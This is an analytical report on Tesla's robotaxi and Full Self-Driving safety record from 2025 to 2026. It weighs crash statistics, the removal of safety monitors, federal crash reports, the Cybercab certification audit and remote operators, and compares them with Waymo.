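In November Tesla published a comparison of crash rates. Customers using the software had 715 major collisions in North America over more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla estimated the national average at one per 699,000 miles.

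The difference is smaller in a comparison with other Teslas. The table uses Tesla's figures from early 2026, as reported by Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using Full Self-Driving, with the customer supervising | 5.3 million |
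| Tesla driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 |
| Average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 |

Customers using the software went eight times as far between major collisions as the average driver, but only about 2.4 times as far as people driving Teslas manually with active safety. The benefit also depends on the type of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports a collision rate lower than that of the manually driven Teslas by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on smaller city through-roads and 40% on local streets.

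Even these comparisons may be too favorable, because customers choose when to use the software. In the European document, Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving situation. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that customers probably use the software on easier miles. He also notes that the national average covers cars with an average age of more than 12 years, and includes crashes in which a car needed a tow but no airbag deployed, which Tesla generally leaves out of its figures. He concludes that the comparison shows nothing useful about the software's safety.

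Tesla defends its comparison with manually driven Teslas by saying that it collects both sets of data in the same way. It describes the national average as an estimate that relies on unavoidable assumptions.

### Why supervised miles answer a different question

Tesla's collision rates, like Waymo's supervised record in Phoenix, reflect the software and the human supervisor together, so they do not show how often the car would crash without one.

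If customers had prevented, for example, one major collision every 100,000 miles, they would have prevented 36,000 over 3.6 billion miles, about 50 times the 715 that happened. Tesla's published rate would still be the same.

Tesla counts a crash if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a takeover just before impact does not remove the crash from the record. Koopman considers five seconds too short, since federal crash reporting uses 30. A longer window would include more crashes that followed a failed takeover, but it would still not show how often drivers prevented a crash by taking over.

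Tesla argued to European regulators that the driver's ability to take over was one reason for the low collision rates, and that it would be a mistake to judge the software on its maneuvers alone. It said the system uses technology to "augment, rather than replace, human oversight". That is a reasonable defense of a Level 2 product, but it weakens the same collision rates as evidence that a car would be safe without a driver.

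The customer miles do help Tesla develop its software. Six billion miles is about 300 times what Waymo had driven automatically by the time it opened to the public in Phoenix, and customers drive in far more places and kinds of weather. If a hazard occurs once every 10 million miles, Tesla's customers would have met it about 600 times, compared with about twice for Waymo's cars. Tesla can also learn from cars that people are driving themselves. It said in its *Q4 and FY 2025 Update* that its fleet can collect more than 500 years' worth of continuous driving data every day, or over 130 million miles at Tesla's assumed speed of 30 mph.

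Tesla could also get better evidence of readiness from the customer miles by simulating what would have happened in a sample of takeovers if the human had not taken over, as Waymo did in Phoenix. Tesla has not published any such results. When an investor asked on the October earnings call for the robotaxis' intervention rate, Musk and Elluswamy gave mileage and timing but no rate.

Musk has also described readiness in terms of total mileage, which doesn't specify how well the car must drive. In January 2026 he said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, after earlier suggesting that 6 billion would be enough, Electrek reported. Tesla began removing monitors that month, before it reached 10 billion. Musk may have meant that figure to apply to customers' cars across the country, not to a few cars in Austin.

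### Errors on video and early crashes

Within days of the launch, riders posted videos of robotaxis entering the wrong lane, speeding, braking suddenly and dropping passengers off in intersections. On June 23, NHTSA said it knew of the incidents and had contacted Tesla for more information. Other riders posted videos of trouble-free trips, and an error rate can't be calculated from either set of videos. Still, Koopman told Reuters that it was very early to see so many examples of poor driving, given how few cars were on the road.

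Tesla also had to report crashes to NHTSA. It reported 17 in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor in the car. Until the spring of 2026, it withheld the description of every crash as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated cars withheld all its descriptions, and Tesla had argued that publishing them would harm it financially because competitors could use them to judge its progress.

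Outsiders could see basic details of each crash, such as the speed and what the car had hit or been hit by, but these could be misleading. Based on these details, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* listed a "collision with cyclist" and a collision "while backing" in September. In the first, a pedicab had clipped the mirror of a Tesla stopped at a red light. In the second, another car had backed into the Tesla. The reports had also initially listed airbag deployments in two crashes that had none, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026).

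By mid-May 2026, Tesla had released all 17 descriptions, which make it possible to sort the crashes by what happened.

| What happened | July to November 2025 | December 2025 to March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The Tesla hit an object or parked vehicle while driving itself | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A remote worker drove the Tesla into an object | 1 | 1 | 2 |
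| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Most of these crashes were minor. Two caused minor injuries, one of them to a monitor who sought medical attention after an SUV hit the Tesla from behind. In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the Tesla was stopped, so the monitor's stop button could not have helped.

The crashes in the second row are better evidence about the software. The cars hit a chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck and two curbs, one of them after a tire puncture. A monitor who noticed in time could have stopped the car before some of these collisions, but it is hard to judge from the passenger seat the gap on the car's left side, where its mirror hit the tow truck. The two crashes under remote driving began when a monitor asked for help, while a safety driver could have taken the wheel.

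The descriptions are useful for judging the crashes that occurred. They still leave out how often monitors pressed the button and what would have happened if they had not, so they are not useful for estimating how many more crashes there would have been without monitors.

### One crash per 55,000 miles

On January 29, 2026, a week after Tesla began removing monitors, Electrek estimated that its Austin robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. It divided roughly 500,000 miles by the nine crashes Tesla had reported from July through November. It compared this rate with two figures for human drivers, one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and about one crash of any kind per 200,000 miles. Even with a monitor aboard, the robotaxis crashed about nine times as often as people by the first figure and nearly four times as often by the second.

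The count of nine is reliable, but the mileage is not. Electrek read it from a chart in Tesla's quarterly update, which shows cumulative paid miles and does not separate Austin from the Bay Area. This could bias the estimate in either direction:

- If the chart includes paid rides in the Bay Area, the Austin cars drove fewer miles than Electrek assumed and crashed more often. In October Elluswamy put Austin's total at just over 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.
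- If the chart covers only Austin, it presumably leaves out miles between paid rides, when the cars also had crashes. At least five of the nine happened with no passenger aboard, so counting all the miles would make the crash rate lower.

Other mileage estimates also disagree. Fortune (2026) put the total at 700,000 paid miles through November, which would mean one crash per 78,000 miles. But according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026), Tesla said in late January only that it had passed 600,000 miles.

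Chance adds further uncertainty. If the robotaxis drove 500,000 miles and crashes occur independently, nine crashes are consistent with a true rate between one per 29,000 miles and one per 121,000 miles.

The human rate of one per 500,000 miles counts crashes, but Tesla's rate, like Waymo's, should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles, which is about one per 300,000 miles. This reduces the ratio of Tesla's rate to the human rate from nine to between five and six.

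Most of the nine crashes would probably not have been reported to the police if ordinary drivers had been involved, so Tesla's rate is better compared with a human rate that includes unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Applying these shares to the number of crashed vehicles gives a human rate of roughly one crashed vehicle per 140,000 miles, and Tesla's rate is about 2.5 times that. Even this human rate may not include contacts as slight as a clipped mirror. Uber drivers in San Francisco reported about one crash per 65,000 miles in 2020, close to Electrek's estimate for Tesla, although San Francisco's streets are more crowded.

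In February Electrek (2026) updated its estimate to 14 crashes, or one per 57,000 miles, and compared that rate with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. That comparison is also doubtful, because Tesla describes minor collisions in its European document as impacts that nearly trigger the airbag system, and several of the Austin contacts were probably too light to count.

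The evidence therefore does not establish that the robotaxis crashed several times as often as human drivers, but it also gave Tesla little support for removing the monitors. As Electrek noted, the monitors may have prevented other crashes, in which case the software alone would have had a higher crash rate. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without a serious-injury crash would exclude only rates above 6 per million miles, a rate about 35 times Waymo's human benchmark for Austin.

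Electrek saw signs of improvement because Tesla had only one crash in October and one in November. Six more followed in December and January. Without monthly mileage, it is impossible to tell whether the cars were crashing more often per mile or driving more.

### Musk's deadlines

Tesla missed most of the dates Musk gave in 2025 for operating without monitors and expanding the service.

| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | What happened |
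|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Unsupervised rides in Austin by June | The service opened in June with a monitor in every car |
| July 2025 | Access for perhaps half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla served parts of two metropolitan areas |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | Tesla tested empty cars in December and gave the first public rides without monitors on January 22, 2026 |
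| October 2025 | Service in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, including in Nevada, Florida and Arizona | Tesla had no service in those three states by the end of the year |

Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction, and Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reported the second. Musk made the other two on the October earnings call.

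The Austin fleet also stayed small. Musk had predicted 500 cars by the end of the year, but a student who tracked the service through its app found only 32, and usually fewer than ten were running at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. VectorShift reports that in January Tesla counted well over 500 cars across Austin and the Bay Area. Both counts could be right if most of the cars were in California, where each had a driver.

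On the October call, Musk said Tesla aimed to be "paranoid" about deployment because even one accident would make headlines around the world. The missed deadlines are consistent with that, since Tesla kept its monitors even though removing them would have fulfilled a public promise. The small fleet also limited how many people it exposed to mistakes. But on the same call, Elluswamy said there were "no notable issues" with the robotaxis, which had already had at least seven crashes, including the one after which a monitor sought medical attention.

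A delay is stronger evidence of caution if the company explains what it was waiting for. Waymo described its tests, though it kept the passing scores private. Musk gave dates and mileage totals but did not say what crash rate or test result the cars had to reach, so outsiders could not tell what had changed between October, when Tesla still needed its monitors, and January, when it began to remove them.

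## Tesla's rides without monitors, 2026

Tesla began removing its safety monitors on January 22, 2026, seven months after its robotaxi service opened in Austin. By November, its robotaxis were carrying the public with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and many of them were a new model with no steering wheel. Tesla released its first safety report on these cars in October, after they had driven about three million miles.

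### From a few cars to eight areas

In December 2025 Tesla tested cars in Austin with nobody inside. It opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026, starting with "a few" cars mixed into a fleet that still had monitors.

Observers saw chase cars following some of the robotaxis without monitors. Tesla has not explained what their occupants could do. They were still doing much of a monitor's job if they could stop the robotaxi from the chase car, but if they could only help after it had stopped or crashed, the robotaxi had to handle emergencies alone.

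Tesla said in January that it planned to enter seven more cities in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had added only Dallas and Houston and widened its service area around Austin. It added Florida in July.

| Metro area | First public rides without a monitor | Service area in late 2026, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 22 | 690 |
| Dallas | April 18 | 150 |
| Houston | April 18 | 254 |
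| Miami | July 3 | 59 |
| Orlando | July 21 | 26 |
| Tampa | July 21 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2 | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 9 | 274 |

Everywhere except Austin, Tesla opened to the public without monitors. It may have tested in the other cities with staff on board first, but it skipped the seven months of monitored public rides it had started with in Austin. When Waymo removes the safety driver in a new city, it carries only its own employees at first.

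In August an independent tracker found no monitor on any of the 170 Austin rides it had logged, in 54 different cars. If those rides were typical, monitors were present on at most about 1.8% of rides, with 95% confidence by the rule of three. Tesla had therefore stopped using monitors on nearly all its Austin rides within about seven months of the first removal.

Tesla also restricted the hours at first. The Cybercab, its new two-seat robotaxi, had an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). On November 12, Tesla began running all eight services around the clock.

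### Registered cars and working cars

The size of Tesla's fleet depends on how it is counted. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles lists the vehicles that each company may operate without a driver, and the number listed for Tesla grew quickly in the fall.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas | Of which Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | About 420 | 45 |
| October 21 | 811 | 449 |
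| November 10 | 1,302 | – |
| December 4 | 1,958 | 1,224 |

On November 10 Tesla passed Waymo, which had 1,297 vehicles on the list. But a registered car may not be in service. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that in early December Robotaxi Tracker, which relies on volunteers and public data, put Tesla's fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles. That is about two-thirds of the number registered in Texas alone. Volunteers probably miss some cars, so the number in service may lie between the two figures.

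Mileage is a better measure of how much the cars are used. For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Musk called the competition no contest. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally.

### What Texas required

Texas has allowed cars to operate without a human driver since 2017. Under that law, the car must be able to obey traffic laws, carry a recording device, comply with federal vehicle standards, and be titled, registered and insured. The owner of the automated driving system counts as the driver if the car breaks a traffic law. Cities cannot add their own rules, so Austin could not have required Tesla to keep monitors in its cars.

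Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, added a state authorization for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver. To get it, a company must state in writing that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and will reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also provide a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend, restrict or revoke the authorization if it finds that the cars endanger the public.

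Texas can stop a service that has gone wrong, but the state does not test the cars or set a maximum crash rate. Each company certifies its own system as good enough, much as it does in Arizona. California now also requires test miles and a description of the safety case.

The authorization requirement also came too late to affect Tesla's first removal of monitors, in Austin in January 2026. The department had to write its rules first, and companies did not need authorization until late May.

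Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions than in other states. Nevada approved a Tesla service in August, but Tesla had not opened in Las Vegas by November.

### What Tesla cited

Tesla has not published a safety case for its robotaxis, the criteria it used to remove the monitors, or an analysis of the crashes the monitors may have prevented. Before January 22, its public evidence was mainly mileage and collision rates from customers supervising the software.

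Tesla was also still withholding its descriptions of the robotaxis' crashes in February, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) noted. Tesla therefore removed the monitors before anyone outside the company and the federal government could read its accounts of the crashes in monitored cars.

On the July 22 earnings call, Tesla's AI chief, Elluswamy, said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He had used a similar phrase about the monitored cars in October 2025. Both claims depended on what Tesla considered notable. In the federal data, the cars without monitors had nine crashes between May and July.

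At the Cybercab's launch in September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million miles without monitors. The total is evidence of experience, but it is little evidence of safety without the number of crashes. Tesla did not report the two figures together until October.

### How far the cars have driven without monitors

Tesla's announcements allow an estimate of how quickly the driving increased. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives the September figure.

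| Period in 2026 | Miles without monitors at the end | Average per day during the period |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 22 | 380,000 | 2,100 |
| July 22 to September 3 | 1 million | 14,000 |
| September 3 to October 21 | 3.3 million | 48,000 |

In *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, Dow (2026) called the September figure a sharp increase. The daily average then more than tripled again. The fleet grew slowly during the first six months, so few people were exposed to faults Tesla had not found. By October, the cars were driving as far in eight days as they had in those six months.

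Waymo would need to drive 13.5 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. Even 3.3 million miles is about a quarter of that distance.

On December 2 Tesla announced that its cars had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Tesla did not give a breakdown, and Kothari writes that it was not clear whether the total included supervised driving. If all the miles were unsupervised, the cars must have averaged about 160,000 miles a day since October 21, which is possible because the fleet was growing quickly.

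### Crashes without monitors

The most detailed count of these crashes comes from a critic of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 24 crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis in federal data through September, one of which sent someone to the hospital. There were none before May, three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

Motorhead puts the driverless mileage through September at nearly 2 million. With 24 crashes, that is one crash per 83,000 miles, or 12 per million. If crashes occur independently, this count is consistent with a true rate between about 8 and 18 per million miles.

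Two comparisons help to interpret this rate:

- The monitored cars in Austin had about 18 crashes per million miles by Electrek's estimate. The rate without monitors is lower, but both are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference. Tesla had also changed the software and added cities in the meantime.
- Waymo averaged about 5.6 crashes per million miles in four cities, by Jang's estimate. Tesla's rate is about twice that. But Jang's figure for Waymo in Austin alone was about 10, and much of Tesla's driving has been there.

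These data show no sign that crashes became more frequent after the monitors left, and some indication that Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's. Neither conclusion is firm, partly because the totals do not separate crashes in which the robotaxi hit something from those in which it was hit.

Tesla's cars without monitors seem to have crashed less often per mile as the fleet grew, although with so few crashes this could be chance. Assuming they drove at their late-summer pace in the last days of July, they had driven about 500,000 miles by the end of that month and had nine crashes, or one per 57,000 miles. In August and September they drove about 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or one per 100,000 miles. Motorhead, by contrast, argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage.

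In August, one of the robotaxis crashed through bollards, as TechRadar reported in *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. Bollards are stationary, so the crash raises the same concern as the collisions of Tesla's monitored cars with poles, curbs and parked vehicles. A single incident does not show how often the software makes this mistake.

### The October safety report

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on October 22. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written news brief, gives the main results. The cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) through October 18. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

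If these figures are right, they are the best evidence so far in favor of Tesla's cars. The cars had no injury crashes, where human drivers would have been expected to have nine. By the rule of three, this excludes an injury crash rate above one-third of the human rate, with 95% confidence. The airbag result is weaker because human drivers would have had only four such crashes, so it excludes only rates above three-quarters of the human rate.

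Tesla's human benchmark also looks plausible. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, slightly below the 3.25 Waymo uses for Austin. But Tesla's cars had mostly been off the road between midnight and 6 a.m., when human drivers crash more often per mile. If Tesla did not adjust for this, the comparison was somewhat too favorable to Tesla. The brief also lists California among the places covered, where every Tesla robotaxi has a driver, so the total may include some supervised miles. There are probably few, because the total is close to the 3.3 million unsupervised miles reported that week.

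The claim of zero injuries is harder to reconcile with Motorhead's count, which includes a driverless crash that led to a hospital visit. Loynds describes a Cybercab crash at 5 mph in Austin that caused a "minor" injury requiring hospital treatment, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both of the Cybercab's reported injury crashes to high-speed tests with a driver. Tesla may have defined injuries more narrowly, or one of the accounts may have miscategorized a crash.

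Tesla's result would survive one injury crash, because one crash where nine were expected would still exclude a rate above about half the human rate. The discrepancy is more important as a reason to check the underlying reports, especially since Tesla has revised them before. According to EVXL, Tesla updated a July 2025 crash report five months later to add that someone had been injured and taken to the hospital.

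The report also provides little evidence about severe crashes. Even zero serious-injury crashes in 3.3 million miles would rule out only rates above 0.9 per million miles, about five times Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. The analysis came nine months after Tesla first removed monitors, so it could not have been a reason for removing them.

### A car without a steering wheel

On September 3 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It extended the service to Dallas on November 19 and planned to add Miami on December 10.

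With a Model Y, Tesla can put a person back behind the wheel if the software develops a fault, as Cruise did with its cars and Waymo did on freeways. It cannot do that with a standard Cybercab. For supervised tests, Tesla uses Cybercabs with steering wheels and brake pedals. These test cars have appeared in crash reports from Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

Austin's fire department said the missing controls could make it harder to move a stalled Cybercab that is blocking the way. It trained firefighters to move the car using its touchscreen. San Francisco's firefighters had complained about the same problem with Waymo and Cruise cars, even though those had steering wheels.

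The software was new too. Musk described the Cybercab's version as "a complete overhaul of the software architecture", with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) as the previous version. Some of its components were already running in the other robotaxis. Tesla's record with older software therefore applies only partly to the Cybercab, and the billions of miles driven under customers' supervision apply even less. Tesla could address this by testing the new version against the old one and publishing the comparison, but it has not done so.

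In its first two months, the Cybercab appeared in eight federal crash reports. Loynds, who relied on a count by Electrek, writes that four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved supervised ones. The reports include these events:

- One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph.
- Another crossed a sidewalk at 3 mph and drove off the curb.
- Another driver hit a Cybercab in a parking lot.
- Somebody rear-ended one that was in traffic with no driver on board.
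- In Florida, a supervised Cybercab was in a crash with a passenger car at 53 mph. The report lists injuries as "unknown".

According to Webtekno, none of the four driverless cars was going faster than about 5 mph. Low speeds make injuries less likely, but driving across a sidewalk even at 3 mph could be dangerous to somebody walking there. Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so its crash rate cannot be calculated.

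### Who certified the Cybercab

American carmakers do not need government approval before they sell a car. NHTSA sets the safety standards, and each company certifies that its vehicles meet them, though the agency can investigate afterward. Many of these standards assume that a car has a human driver, mirrors and a pedal.

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxis also lack conventional controls, instead asked NHTSA for permission and received it in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

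NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. Its summary, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wanted to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to the Cybercab. The central dispute is whether a standard such as a brake pedal rule applies to a car without a pedal. If it does, Tesla should have sought an exemption; otherwise, it may have complied.

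Federal policy may be moving in Tesla's direction. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA had begun work on eight changes to its standards over the previous year, including changes for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. In June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. But the existing standards stay in force until it finishes this work. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency fully supports automated vehicles but has to make sure companies follow the law.

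On September 10, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions about the certification under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Therefore, only NHTSA can review Tesla's reasoning.

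The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment, not how well it drives. A Cybercab could drive well and still violate a federal standard, such as one for mirrors. But the result could affect the service in Texas, where a company has to state that its driverless cars comply with federal law. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab did not comply, Tesla's statement would be wrong.

### Speeding in school zones

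A second federal inquiry concerns a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies at certain hours. NHTSA received the petition on September 23 and opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency listed four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

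This is much less evidence than there was against Waymo for passing stopped school buses, since Austin's school district alone documented 24 violations. Anyone can file such a petition, and NHTSA may deny it. Still, the allegation is worth checking, because a crash record would probably not reveal this fault either.

It is fairly easy to check whether Tesla's robotaxis obey school-zone speed limits, because Tesla knows where the zones are, when their lower limits apply and how fast its cars were going. Tesla could publish the share of trips through active school zones on which a robotaxi exceeded the limit. NHTSA could also ask for this figure, even if it decides not to open a full investigation.

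### Caution, or a removal in name only

Tesla's approach in the first half of 2026 can look sensibly gradual. It removed the monitors from a few cars and kept them in the others, had staff follow some of the driverless cars, and limited the service's area and hours. Waymo also started small in Chandler, and ran supervised and driverless vans at the same time. If a fault appears once every 100,000 miles, a fleet driving 2,100 miles a day will encounter it about every seven weeks, which leaves time to fix it.

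A less charitable reading is that Tesla moved the monitor to another car so that it could announce rides with no monitor on board. The company had already missed Musk's deadline for removing monitors. On this view, "unsupervised" was misleading as long as employees were following the robotaxis, and the miles driven that way were weak evidence of how the robotaxis would perform alone. Tesla could answer this objection by publishing how many of its first 380,000 miles were driven with a chase car behind, and whether its staff ever intervened.

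A chase car is a reasonable precaution, and removing the monitor is still a real change when one is used, because the person in it can do less than a monitor sitting next to the controls. But Tesla should not have counted those miles as fully unsupervised if staff in the chase car could stop the robotaxi.

By the fall, the removal of monitors could no longer be described as "in name only." Tesla's robotaxis were driving tens of thousands of miles a day, and following each one would have required about as many employees as keeping the monitors inside. It was also becoming harder to call the rollout "gradual," because daily mileage rose more than twentyfold between July and October while Tesla introduced a new vehicle and a new version of the software.

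Critics have mostly objected to what Tesla keeps private. Fortune reported in February that Dan O'Dowd, founder of the software watchdog The Dawn Project, said the company was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is". His claim goes further than the evidence, since a company may also withhold data to protect itself from competitors. Philip Koopman has objected to Tesla's customer data because people probably use the software on easier miles. A similar objection applies to the robotaxis, because Tesla chooses their streets and hours.

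Tesla's defenders point to how the cars drive. Koopman was troubled by the early videos from Austin, but Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University told Reuters that the car had "handled the situations very well". Reviewers of the Cybercab in September were also divided, describing a smooth ride but complaining of hesitant driving, long waits and drop-offs in the wrong place.

The October figures are stronger evidence for the defenders' case than the videos were, because they cover every trip, not just those filmed. But the record does not reflect Tesla's software alone. Some of Tesla's remote staff can steer and brake the cars, and by Motorhead's count they were driving in three of the robotaxi crashes after January 22.

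## Remote staff who help cars without a driver

A car without a driver may still get help from people elsewhere. Waymo's remote staff respond to the car's requests for help but don't drive it, while Tesla's can also drive the car at low speed. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described the usual arrangement in its reply. Its staff can only advise, and a truck that gets no answer has to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's reply departed most clearly from this arrangement.

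### One request, step by step

In its own reply to Markey, dated February 17, Waymo explained what happens when one of its cars asks for help:

1. **The car asks a question.** It has met something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed.
2. **Software finds a person.** The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars. They wait in a shared pool.
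3. **The car keeps working on the problem.** It stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.
4. **The agent answers.** The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle. On average the answer arrives within seconds of the request.
5. **The car decides what to do.** It can follow the advice, delay or refuse. In one example that Waymo published, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride through it.

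Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked and stopped in its lane by itself. An agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reported.

Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the collision. This design doesn't depend on the car's connection to remote staff, but it is not always safer. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over before remote staff could intervene.

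### Why remote driving is harder

A car that only gets advice from remote staff can usually wait for it. When a remote operator drives the car, every delay affects control, because the operator sees the road late and the car receives steering and braking commands late.

Driving slowly is the simplest protection against signal delay. If a signal takes 250 milliseconds in each direction, the median Waymo gives for its overseas staff, at least half a second passes between an event on the road and the car's response to a remote operator, not counting the operator's own reaction time. In that half second, a car travels 22 feet at 30 mph, about 7 feet at 10 mph and 1.5 feet at 2 mph.

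Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance. The companies that disclosed typical one-way delays reported 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds.

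A lost connection is also more serious in remote driving, because the person in control can no longer see the road or steer. Waymo says that one of its cars that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

### Whether Waymo's 2020 account still holds

In 2020 Waymo said that its remote staff could not drive its cars and that nothing urgent depended on them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* defines "driverless" to exclude any trip on which a person, in the car or elsewhere, is expected to take over part of the driving.

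The first half of that account was still mostly accurate in February 2026. Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving.

But Waymo has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo said in the letter that it had never used the tool outside training, but the letter predates the June freeway update, which let remote staff do more for cars that had entered closed lanes.

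Whether remote staff are needed for anything urgent depends on how "urgent" is defined. Waymo says the car handles braking and evasive maneuvers without them, and its description of its system supports this. But Waymo (2026) also told California regulators that a car asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent responds. The delay may not endanger the car, but a quick response can be urgent if an ambulance is behind it.

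### What Tesla's operators can do

Tesla told Markey in a March 26 reply that its operators help when a car sends a request or a rider asks, and that they connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns them to it. They can send the car guidance, change its path or destination, restart its systems, lock or unlock its doors, and move it a short distance forward or backward.

As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can also drive the car to move it out of a bad position without waiting for a Tesla employee or an emergency worker to reach it. Tesla says in its letter that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, it says the car has to be stationary first.

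Tesla called this rare but did not say how many operators it employs, how often they help or how often they drive.

By July 2026 Tesla had reported three crashes with a remote operator driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026):

- In July 2025, after a car in Austin would not move forward, an operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
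- In January 2026, an operator who took over to help with navigation drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

A later count included three such crashes after January 22. The first crash on Electrek's list happened before that date, so the two counts together imply at least four by the end of September.

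All three speeds on Electrek's list are within Tesla's 10 mph limit. The limit makes a crash less severe, but it does not stop an operator from misjudging what is in front of the car. Operators also tend to take over in awkward places, because that is where the software gets stuck.

Crash reports can't show how often remote driving goes wrong, because they leave out interventions that didn't end in a crash. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but that would be true however safe remote driving was. The rate depends on the total number of takeovers, which only Tesla knows. Three crashes in 30 takeovers would be alarming, while three in 30,000 might be acceptable.

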